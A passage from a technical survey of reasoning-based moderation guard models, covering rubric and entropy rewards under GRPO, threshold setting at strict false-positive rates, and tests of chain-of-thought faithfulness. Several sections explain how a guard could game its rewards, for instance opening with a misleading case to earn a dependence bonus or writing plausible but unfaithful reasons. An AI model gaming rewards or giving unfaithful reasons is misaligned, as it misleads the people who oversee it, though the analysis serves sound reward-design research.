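It also leaves in place a side effect of GRPO's scaling. Suppose all eight verdicts are right and all the traces have an acceptable length, but the judge gives four of them 0.8 and the other four 0.7. Under Meta's weights, the total rewards differ by only 0.025. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four right and four wrong verdicts. On easy posts, a judge's slight preference can influence training as strongly as a difference in accuracy. RSafe's version of GRPO avoids this problem because it does not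 divide by the standard deviation.

### BLM-Guard's critiques

*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for short video advertisements on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. For each output, a "guide model" receives the trace, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It writes principles for that case, such as clear causal reasoning or correct attribution of the risk, and gives each a weight. It then scores the output 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle, and the weighted sum becomes the critique reward.

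This reward is added to two others. One is for the format, and the other gives 0.5 for identifying the right risk scenario, such as misleading marketing, and 0.5 for identifying the specific type of violation.

| Training stage | Strict accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| Reinforcement learning without critiques | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.781 |
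| Reinforcement learning with critiques | 0.914 | 0.969 | 0.845 |

Strict accuracy requires both the scenario and the violation type to be right. Reinforcement learning with critiques raised it by 11.3 points, compared with 1.8 points without them. F1 rose by 7.5 points with critiques and 2.7 points without.

Better reasoning is only one possible source of the gain. The guide model is given the correct labels, and its score depends partly on the conclusion, so a near miss can earn partial credit where the label reward would count it as a complete failure. Yang and colleagues also skip any group in which all the rewards are equal. Critiques make these ties rarer, so more advertisements contribute to training.

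The consistency score is weaker evidence because a GPT-4o guide model assigns it by checking traces against moderation principles, much as the reward does. A guard that had learned to write traces such a model rates highly would also score higher. The false-alarm rate is unclear too, because the paper reports an accuracy of 0.986 for BLM-Guard on advertisements with no risk in one column, but a recall of 0.781 on non-risky advertisements in another.

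Writing new principles for every output is also a problem for GRPO, which depends on comparing rollouts for the same input. If the guide model emphasises causal clarity when scoring one rollout and risk attribution when scoring the next, part of the difference in reward comes from the change of criteria. To avoid this, a developer could have the guide model write one set of principles per advertisement and apply it to every rollout for that advertisement.

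*AutoRubric* (2025), on reasoning about images and text, checks each reasoning trace against a list of checkpoints and sets the reward to the share it meets. The paper argues that a single overall score is prone to bias and hides what the judge valued. Its judge doesn't look at the image again when comparing the trace with the checkpoints. This saves computation, but an invented detail can pass if it fits a checkpoint. Similarly, BLM-Guard's guide model receives the trace, labels and guidelines but not the video, so it cannot directly check a claim in the trace, such as that the subtitles promise to double the viewer's income.

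### Plausible reasons and real ones

Even a judge with all the content can assess only what the guard wrote, not the process that produced the verdict. The gardening guard, for example, flags any post containing "Message me" but gives the price as its reason. A good judge would give its trace on the seedlings post full marks. Training would then make the guard more likely to mention prices, but the phrase could still determine the verdict. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the judge rewards plausibility and has no direct way to reward faithfulness.

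In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat this as part of a general problem. They argue that biases towards certain lengths and towards unfaithful reasoning both arise because optimising a proxy for good reasoning can conflict with producing good reasoning. On this view, a better rubric makes the proxy more accurate but doesn't remove the conflict.

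Rubric rewards raised accuracy at Meta and Kuaishou. This suggests that the trace and the verdict are connected somewhere in training, since it is otherwise hard to see why grading the trace would improve the verdict. But it does not show that the trace determines the verdict when the guard is in use, because rubric rewards could improve accuracy in at least two other ways.

One way that rewarding the reasoning could improve verdicts is by giving the guard extra information during training. A rubric that checks whether two profile images match provides feedback that the label does not provide separately. The guard may get better at comparing images and use that ability directly when it reaches a verdict, whatever its trace says. THINKGUARD's gain from critiques written after the verdict shows that this kind of benefit is possible.

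The other is extra training signal. A rubric can give rollouts different scores even when their verdicts all agree, so the guard can still learn from posts that would provide no signal under a label reward. The resulting changes to the network may affect verdicts on other posts.

A developer could test the first explanation by training two guards with the same rubric reward, one that writes the graded text before the verdict and one that writes it afterwards. If accuracy rose equally in both, the gain would not depend on reading the trace before deciding. If it rose only in the guard that writes the text first, that would be good evidence that the guard uses the trace, but it would not show that each stated reason affected the verdict.

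Trace rewards don't always improve accuracy either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested rewards from a judge model, from rules that checked intermediate values and from measures of entropy. None gave a useful learning signal with any of three model sizes on two datasets. Most of these rewards were for individual steps in logic and linear algebra, so the results are weak evidence about a rubric for a whole moderation trace. The paper also found that even plausible signals were highly specific to one kind of problem, which suggests that reward designs may transfer poorly between tasks.

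### Rewarding a decisive trace

One way to avoid a judge is to measure what the guard does after writing its trace. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, apply this idea to hateful memes. They reason that a good explanation should leave the guard sure of the right verdict, while a bad one should leave it confused. They measure this with conditional decision entropy, which for two verdicts is

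H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "hateful" once the guard has read the meme and written its trace. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.1 if the guard is 98% sure of either verdict, 0.5 if it is 80% sure and 0.69 if it is evenly divided. The reward depends on H and on whether the verdict was right:

| State after the trace | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
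| At least 98% sure | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| At most 80% sure | 0 | +0.20 |

Between these levels the reward changes gradually. A correct verdict also receives the usual label reward of 1, so the bonus for being wrong but unsure cannot give a wrong verdict a higher total reward than a right one.

Mei and colleagues tested each part of their method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Hateful Memes dataset. A judge compared the guard's reasoning with human explanations and scored it from 0 to 10.

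| Method | F1, hateful or not | Judge score | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With a policy manual in the cold start | 75.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| With fine-grained labels before binary ones | 78.4 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The entropy reward accounts for 2.7 of the 6.6 points gained in F1. The other 3.9 points came from additions that don't grade the trace. Training first on fine-grained labels, such as the type of attack, also lengthened the average trace from 28 to 52 tokens without a length reward. This fits the idea that a guard writes more when the task requires more reasoning.

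Human annotators also found that the verdict followed from the trace in 100% of ExPO-HM's outputs, compared with 96% for ordinary GRPO. They rated ExPO-HM's traces 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness and GRPO's 1.6. Both comparisons involve the complete method, so they do not isolate the effect of the entropy reward.

Mei and colleagues support entropy as a measure of reasoning quality by reporting a correlation of −0.78 between entropy and judge scores across 60 results from different training methods and random seeds. However, better-trained models could be both more decisive and better at explaining. That would produce the correlation even if decisive traces were no better than indecisive ones from the same model.

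Low entropy also does not show that the trace helped the guard decide. A guard that was 99% sure before writing could produce an irrelevant trace such as "Tomatoes are red", remain 99% sure and receive the full bonus. A guard could also lower its entropy by writing "so this is hateful" in its first sentence, since the verdict then only has to repeat it. To measure what the trace contributed, the reward would need to compare the guard's certainty with and without it.

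The reward also favours overconfidence. Suppose a meme of a certain kind has a 70% chance of being labelled hateful. A guard that is always certain of "hateful" will be right 70% of the time, and its expected reward, without the format score, is

0.7 × 1.20 + 0.3 × (−0.05) = 0.825

A guard that stays 70% sure and samples its verdict accordingly will match the label 58% of the time, so its expected reward is

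0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.664

The label reward alone is higher for the guard that is certain (0.70 versus 0.58), and the entropy reward widens the gap. This can further polarise scores, making thresholds harder to set.

Mei and colleagues argue instead that the reward improves calibration, the match between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. With the 3B model, the Brier score, which measures the error in the guard's probabilities, fell from 0.590 under ordinary GRPO to 0.283. But F1 also rose from 63.4 to 74.7, and fewer wrong verdicts would lower the Brier score on their own. With the 7B model, mean entropy was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones, so the guard was less sure when it was wrong. But an entropy of 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% confidence.

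### Rewarding dependence on the trace

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to directly reward the connection between the trace and the decision. Their model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases. Like moderation, the task has two possible outputs, one much rarer than the other, and the two kinds of mistake have different consequences.

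They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and this reward:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if the decision after the full trace differs from the decision after a shortened one, and 0 if they are the same. One version of the reward cut the trace partway through, and another used an empty one. The reward is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a right decision with dependence 0, and 1.3 for a right decision with dependence 1.

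Neither version of the dependence bonus clearly helped. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before reinforcement learning and 0.520 after training with a label reward alone. With the bonus, it was 0.549 using an empty trace as the comparison and 0.500 using a partial one. Mendi and Bent regard these differences as no larger than the variation between training runs. The same model reached 0.620 when they fine-tuned it to answer without a trace.

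They then tested whether the bonus had made decisions depend more on the content of the traces. Before reinforcement learning, keeping only the first half of the trace changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the trace with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 points estimates how much the content of the first half mattered, beyond the presence of text in the trace's place.

| Training | Difference in each run, in points |
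|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 |
| Label reward only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Label reward and dependence bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The runs with the bonus averaged 8.4 points, compared with 2.9 for those without it, and varied less. The bonus may have limited a loss of dependence, but three runs of each kind are too few to establish this. No run ended above the starting point. Mendi and Bent attribute this to the reward, which compared the full trace with a shortened one but had no filler control. A model could earn the bonus if its verdict depended on having some text in the reasoning slot, regardless of the content.

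Meanwhile, the stated reasons improved, with the share of traces that gave the reference reason for speaking rising from 37.8% to 42.5% with the label reward and 47.4% with the bonus. The size of the increase is uncertain because human annotators often disagreed about these categories. The result still illustrates the objection to grading traces by their text, because a judge would have seen better reasons even though the measured dependence on the trace had not increased.

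### Earning the bonus with a poor first guess

A more basic weakness of the dependence bonus is that its formula gives the bonus to a model that is wrong partway through and right at the end, but not to one that is right throughout. This happens because there are only two possible decisions, so a right final decision can differ from an earlier one only if the earlier one was wrong.

A guard could exploit this by opening with the case for the wrong verdict and saving the decisive fact for the end. On the seedlings post, it might begin with the member's generosity and mention the price only in the last sentence. GRPO would reinforce the misleading opening along with the rest of the rollout. The bonus could even make up for some lost accuracy. A guard that is right only 69% of the time but gets the bonus on every correct verdict would earn the same average reward as one that is right 90% of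 the time and never gets the bonus.

In *Why2Speak*, the model's first guess was already poor, so it did not need to learn such a trick. Without a trace, it chose to speak in almost every case, and its macro-F1 was 0.096. When disrupting the trace changed the decision, the change was also nearly always towards speaking. So when silence was the right answer, the shortened trace could easily produce the wrong decision and earn the full trace a bonus. Correct silence may therefore have earned a higher reward than correct speaking.

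The error rates are consistent with this. The model trained with the empty-trace bonus spoke in 25.4% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, against 32.9% for the model trained on labels alone, but it missed 47.4% of the moments when it should have spoken, against 39.5%. These differences could also be chance variation between runs. The model shows no sign of having learned to make its first guesses worse, but this is weak reassurance because it had little opportunity to find that exploit. In the original training set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards within the group and so provided no training signal.

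The same thing could happen with a guard that outputs "unsafe" whenever its trace is cut short. A dependence bonus would then give extra reward for correct "safe" verdicts and could lower recall. Before using such a reward, a developer should check how accurate the guard's verdicts are without a trace and whether removing the trace changes verdicts mostly in one direction.

AdaGuard has a related reward that deals with part of the problem. When the guard chooses to reason about a policy, it also produces a separate verdict without reasoning, and the reward depends on both:

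| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if the case is hard, +0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Unlike the bonus in *Why2Speak*, this reward penalises reasoning that spoils a correct verdict. The comparison verdict is not part of the rollout that GRPO reinforces, so training does not directly make a mistake in it more likely. The developers also train the guard to answer without reasoning. Its average F1 over six test sets is 89.3 without reasoning and 89.7 with it, so the reward starts from a fairly accurate first guess.

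Comparing a guard's verdicts with and without reasoning still cannot separate the effect of a trace's content from the effect of switching to reasoning mode, and some apparent corrections will be due to chance. If a guard has an even chance of being right on a post in either mode, a quarter of the pairs will look as if reasoning had fixed a mistake. Sampling several verdicts without reasoning would reduce this noise but require more computation.

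Mendi and Bent suggest that future rewards control for content, for example by comparing the real trace with filler of the same length. But a guard trained on that comparison could learn to satisfy it in unintended ways, which would make the comparison less useful as a test. For this reason, they used their other measure, which reads the decision from the model's internal activity, only for evaluation.

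## Setting a threshold after the model has reasoned

Training mostly rewards a guard for a correct verdict, but an operator also needs a score that ranks posts by how likely they are to break the policy, in order to choose how many false alarms to accept. Writing a reasoning trace can make verdicts more accurate but this ranking worse. When false alarms have to be rare, the worse ranking can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

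### How a trace pushes the score to 0 or 1

Just before a guard writes its verdict, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, use the standard formula for turning the logits of the two labels, z_unsafe and z_safe, into a score:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

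Only the difference between the logits matters. A difference of 1 gives a score of 0.73, and a difference of 7 gives 0.999.

A reasoning guard's logits also depend on the trace. If the trace about the seedlings ends with "A price makes this a sale", the word "safe" would contradict it, so the score for "unsafe" will be close to 1. If the guard had instead written that two euros only covers the pot, the score would be close to 0. The score mostly measures whether the label fits the trace, and is weak evidence that the trace is right. Liu and colleagues at Meta give this explanation for why their reasoning guards' scores cluster near 0 and 1.

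Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation on models that answer questions about pictures. In 3,900 traces that mentioned the final answer, they masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They then measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop therefore came from stating the answer in the trace. Long traces did not cause the drop, since they went with lower confidence.

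The same narrowing occurs in models that grade text. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o grade chatbot replies from 1 to 9. The average spread of its probabilities over the grades fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9% when it explained itself first.

Crowded scores are a problem when confident mistakes score as high as confident correct verdicts. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so if every unsafe post scored 0.9999 and every safe one 0.9998, a threshold between the two would work perfectly. Rounding can make the problem worse by erasing differences between scores. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.999 and 0.9999 both become 1. Developers can avoid some of this loss by storing the difference between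 the logits in higher precision.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested nine models on safety classification with reasoning on and off. One was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data, including the reasoning traces. The other eight had no moderation training, and three of those were built to reason. With reasoning off, the researchers skipped the trace or left it empty. In both modes, they supplied the start of the answer field and read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token.

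The table gives averages over nine test sets for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
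| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all nine. The loss in recall shrinks at higher false-positive rates. At 5%, the fine-tuned model's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

Both results for the fine-tuned model come from one set of weights, so the difference between them reflects writing a trace, not training on traces. Training on traces seems to have helped with reasoning off, raising recall at 1% from the original Llama's 31.8% to 40.0%, but with reasoning on, recall fell from 29.5% to 13.8%. One likely reason for the drop is that GPT-4o was given the labels when it wrote the training traces, so trace and label almost always agreed, and the model would have learned to treat that agreement as near-certain.

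Chegini and colleagues also tracked the score through a trace by stopping after each token, adding the start of the answer field, and reading the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, the original Llama-3-8B's score rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily, but partly because a case had to finish above 50% to count as a false alarm. Welch and colleagues provide a better comparison, finding that confidence in the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

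Reasoning can still remove many mistakes. In one of the Apple team's comparisons, Llama-3-8B flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and flagged 63 safe items it had previously passed. This leaves fewer false alarms at the default threshold, but those that remain tend to have scores near 1, and these are the ones that matter under a strict limit on false alarms.

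Suppose the fine-tuned model screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Setting | False alarms | Unsafe items caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, default threshold | 1,515 | 77 | 5% |
| Reasoning on, 1% false positives | 99 | 14 | 12% |
| Reasoning off, 1% false positives | 99 | 40 | 29% |

The first row uses the model's average false-positive rate of 15.3% and recall of 76.9% at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold removes 1,416 false alarms but also loses 63 of the 77 catches. Turning reasoning off recovers 26 of those 63 without adding false alarms.

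An operator should not expect exactly these numbers. The team set a separate threshold for each test set, and some of the sets contain safe items designed to look harmful, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. The averages also hide extreme cases. On XSTest's replies, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe items at the default threshold but none at a 1% false-positive rate. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at the same 1% rate. The set is small, so a handful of safe replies that the model scores as almost certainly unsafe can account for all the false positives allowed.

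### Results from other guards

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found a gap of similar size. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard, the small label-only encoder, caught 44.8% of harmful content, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The Apple experiment is better evidence of the cause because it changes only the mode, while these two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining. Still, the LeanGuard comparison makes it less likely that the Apple result was peculiar to one training run.

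*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports the most polarised scores. For GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. With scores like these, an operator also has almost no way to pick out uncertain cases for a second check. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since the label reward encourages certainty, as does ExPO-HM's reward for decisive traces. Nobody has measured the same guard's scores before and after reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

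ResponseGuard, the label-only guard in the same paper, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit difference by the same constant, reduced the error to 1.5%. But it would not help a reasoning guard at a strict threshold, because it does not change the order of the scores.

Removing the trace does not guarantee useful scores either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) examined how often guards are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which labels content directly and was among the most accurate guards tested, made such errors much more often than the paper's own guard. A developer therefore has to measure recall at the intended false-positive rate for a label-only guard too.

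### Averaging over several traces

Liu and colleagues at Meta stop the score from depending on a single trace by averaging over the traces the guard might have written. If q is the input, r a trace and y the verdict, then

P(y | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(y | r, q)

Nobody can list every possible trace, so the team samples N of them and takes the mean of the scores:

P(y | q) ≈ (1/N) × Σ_i P(y | r_i, q)

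Suppose four traces about the seedlings give scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99. Their average is 0.745. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator would not flag the post, although three of the four scores are above the threshold. The disagreement between the traces is evidence of doubt that no single score provides.

On the second of Meta's three tasks, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05. The baseline was a single trace at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The gain levelled off at about four traces:

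| Traces sampled | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in recall at 90% precision | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first column involves no averaging, so 0.03 of the gain came from sampling at temperature 1.0 or from chance. Averaging added at most 0.02, and the dip at eight traces suggests that random variation is about as large. The best temperatures were between 0.7 and 1.0. Above 1.0, the guard produced more outputs that a program could not read.

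Averaging also helps only if the traces disagree. For a guard like GuardReasoner-VL, whose verdicts on text rarely change from one trace to the next, nearly all the averages would stay close to 0 or 1, and the operator would generate four traces for very little gain. Averaging also doesn't lower the high score of a mistake that the guard repeats in every trace.

Welch and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the majority. They describe it as robust under reasoning, but its performance varied by task. Its ranking quality rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it on visual mathematics problems, but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on identifying pet breeds. The plain answer probability without reasoning reached 0.710 on the pet breeds task. Moderation often resembles identifying pet breeds, because it is a classification problem on which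 reasoning adds little accuracy.

### Answering sub-questions before the final label

Meta's other remedy changes the answer that follows the trace. The guard gives a first decision, answers a few specific questions about the content, and then gives a last decision. For the gardening forum, the answer might look like this:

```
{
  "first_decision": "unsafe",
  "offers_goods": true,
  "states_price": true,
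  "is_gift": false,
  "last_decision": "unsafe"
}
```

On the third task, this format raised the same model's recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The area is a steadier guide to the size of the improvement, because recall at 90% precision can be close to zero when a few false positives have the highest scores, and can jump when those items move down the ranking.

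It is not clear why the format works, since the last decision follows even more text that points to a verdict and should therefore be more predictable. The sub-questions may bring out conflicts. If the first decision is "unsafe" but the guard then answers that the post states no price, that answer weakens the case for "unsafe", and its probability can fall to an intermediate value. A developer could check this by comparing the scores of posts whose sub-answers agree with the first decision with the scores of posts whose sub-answers don't.

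The evidence comes from one task, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it. But the format is worth trying first because it adds only a few dozen tokens, far fewer than three more traces would.

### Combining scores with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues propose running the guard in both modes and averaging the two scores with equal weight. This works well with polarised scores. If the score with reasoning is practically 0 or 1, the average is

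- p_off / 2 when the trace concludes "safe"
- (1 + p_off) / 2 when the trace concludes "unsafe"

where p_off is the score without reasoning. The trace sorts the posts into two groups, and the direct score ranks them within each group. Take the harmless prompt that rose from 9% to 99%, and treat the 9% as its score without reasoning. Its average is 0.54. An unsafe prompt with scores of 0.80 and 0.99 would average 0.895, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them, although their scores after reasoning are identical.

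The largest gains were in hallucination detection, the Apple study's other task, where a model checks whether an answer agrees with its source. On one set of questions about Covid, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. The results for safety are more modest:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
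| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1 | 36.1 | 33.0 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, averaging the two scores recovers most or all of the recall that reasoning lost, but it hardly improves on leaving out the trace. Its advantage is that it roughly matches the accuracy of the better mode at the default threshold. Averaging makes sense for an operator who needs the trace anyway, since the second score requires only one more short pass through the model. An operator who only needs recall at a strict threshold can skip the trace and save most of the computation. None of these four models had moderation training, so a developer would still have to test the method on a fine-tuned moderation model.

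### Asking the guard how certain it is

Another approach is to tell the model in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. The Apple team tested percentages from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, with reasoning on, asking for 90% certainty raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction takes almost no extra compute, but across the test sets the models still did better with reasoning off. The percentage also cannot replace a measured threshold, because a model told to be 99% certain can still be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

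Asking the guard to state its confidence as a number is less reliable. The team had QwQ-32B give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label and compared that number with the label's probability. These are the average recalls at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Source of the score | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

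With reasoning on, the averages are close, but stated confidence caught nothing on four of the nine test sets, probably because models favour a few round numbers. Suppose a guard never states more than 95% confidence that a post is unsafe, and states 95% for most unsafe posts and 3% of safe ones. A threshold of 95% then flags too many safe posts, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no setting gives a 1% false-positive rate. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8, but overall correlation is a poor measure of agreement at the top of the ranking.

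### Training a guard to give a graded score

*FlexGuard* makes the number itself the training target. Ding and colleagues had a large model grade the severity of each training example from 0 to 100 and adjusted the grades to agree with the original safe or unsafe labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a rationale, a category of harm and a severity score, and then trained it further with GRPO. If r is the target score and r̂ the guard's score, the reward for the score is

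2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| / max(r, 100 − r)

For a target of 70, a score of 60 gets a reward of 1.43 and a score of 0 gets −2. A label reward with a threshold of 40 would count scores of 60 and 95 as equally correct, so it would not train the guard to distinguish between them. A correct category adds 1 to the reward, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

The team tested the guard under strict, moderate and loose definitions of "unsafe", choosing a threshold for each on a small validation set. Its average F1 on prompts was 81.8, compared with 75.1 for Qwen3Guard with thresholds chosen the same way. When the reward covered only the category, the average fell to 69.7, below the 77.9 reached by supervised training on the adjusted scores. The graded reward therefore seems essential to the method.

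This is good evidence that a reasoning guard can learn to grade severity, but F1 at three levels of strictness does not show how many violations the guard catches at a 1% false-positive rate. A written score can still produce ties, as stated confidence does. The target scores are also rough: the grading model agreed with human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies before the adjustment, which added only about two points to each.

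### Choosing the threshold on real traffic

An operator needs many safe posts to set a strict threshold. With 1,000 safe posts, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten that score highest, and the actual rate in use could plausibly fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The posts should come from the operator's own platform, because the mix of easy and misleading content determines how many safe posts score near 1.

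The operator also has to set the threshold on the same kind of score that the guard will use. A cut-off of 0.999 may suit single traces, but it would be far too strict for averages of four traces, where one trace with the opposite verdict can lower the score to about 0.75.

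## Testing whether the reasoning determines the verdict

A reasoning guard's score depends heavily on its trace, which is why its scores cluster near 0 and 1. But the guard could already be likely to answer "unsafe" once it has read the seedlings post, write a trace to match, and then take its label from the trace. That early tendency would then have determined the verdict, even though the trace produced the label. To test whether the stated reasons determined the verdict, a developer has to change something and see whether the verdict changes too. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the verdict changes.

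Two 2023 papers introduced much of the method. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted biased hints in prompts and found that models could give plausible reasons for an answer without mentioning the hint that had led to it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and asked the model to answer immediately. The answer depended more on the trace for some tasks and model sizes than for others.

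| Test | What the developer does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Generates a new trace for the same input | The verdict depends on which trace the guard happens to write | Whether the guard needs a trace at all |
| Remove | Leaves the trace empty and asks for the label | The guard decides differently without a trace | Whether the content mattered, or only the unfamiliar format |
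| Cut short | Keeps the opening and asks for the label | The later text affected the verdict | Whether the opening already justified a first impression |
| Replace | Inserts a trace that argues for the opposite verdict | The guard takes its verdict from the text | What made the guard write its own trace |
| Plant a cue | Adds an irrelevant detail and checks whether the trace mentions it | A detail missing from the trace affected the verdict | Whether the reasons in the trace also mattered |
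| Probe | Predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations before the trace begins | Information about the verdict is already there | Whether the guard uses that information |

### What stable verdicts can show

Most published evidence on guard models comes from resampling. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports that GuardReasoner's verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs after a majority vote over new traces. GuardReasoner-VL was trained with reinforcement learning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that its verdicts had flip rates of 2.5% on text and 7.8% on images, with five traces per input. These figures do not show that reinforcement learning made verdicts more stable, because the guards differ in more than their training and the GuardReasoner-VL figures come from comparing pairs of traces instead of taking a majority vote.

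A pairwise flip rate can also describe quite different guards. If the guard gives its less common verdict on a post with probability p, two traces disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

A rate of 2.5% could mean that the guard has about a 1.3% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each post, or that its verdict is a coin toss on 5% of posts and never changes on the rest. Counting flips for each post would distinguish the two cases and, in the second, identify the posts that need another check.

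Dongbin Na, who wrote both papers, infers that the guards mostly reach a verdict first and justify it afterwards. Na argues that if the verdict after the trace matches the one the guard would give from the input alone with probability at least 1 − ε, the trace can change the verdict on at most a share ε of inputs. Na uses the 5.08% from resampling as the measurement of ε.

But resampling only compares verdicts reached after a trace, and doesn't measure y₀, the verdict the guard would reach without one. Suppose a guard wrongly passes 300 of 1,000 posts without a trace, but always reaches the right verdict with one. Resampling the traces would flip no verdicts, even though reasoning had corrected 300 of them. A low flip rate could therefore result from either sound reasoning or justification after the fact.

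Na also argues that GuardReasoner's training pushes the final verdict towards y₀, because it favours traces that support the correct label. But y₀ may be wrong, so pushing the verdict towards the correct label doesn't always push it towards y₀.

The correlation between trace length and correctness in GuardReasoner-VL was −0.03, and Na takes this as a sign that the extra tokens make little difference. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because the guard may write longer traces for difficult posts. If the longer traces helped, they could raise accuracy on those posts to the level of the easy ones, and the correlation would still be about zero. A better test would vary trace length on the same post.

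### The same guard with and without its trace

Na's argument requires comparing one guard's verdicts on the same inputs with and without a reasoning trace. Chegini and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. Their Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data, was more accurate with reasoning than without, so reasoning must have changed some of its verdicts. The difference in accuracy does not show how many, because verdicts that reasoning corrected and verdicts it made wrong offset each other in the average.

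This result doesn't show how often reasoning changes the verdict. Accuracy would rise by 4 points if reasoning corrected 5% of verdicts and spoiled 1%, but also if it corrected 15% and spoiled 11%. Anyone with the two sets of outputs could find out by counting the verdicts that flipped. For the original Llama-3-8B, the earlier count of false alarms does show that reasoning changed hundreds of verdicts.

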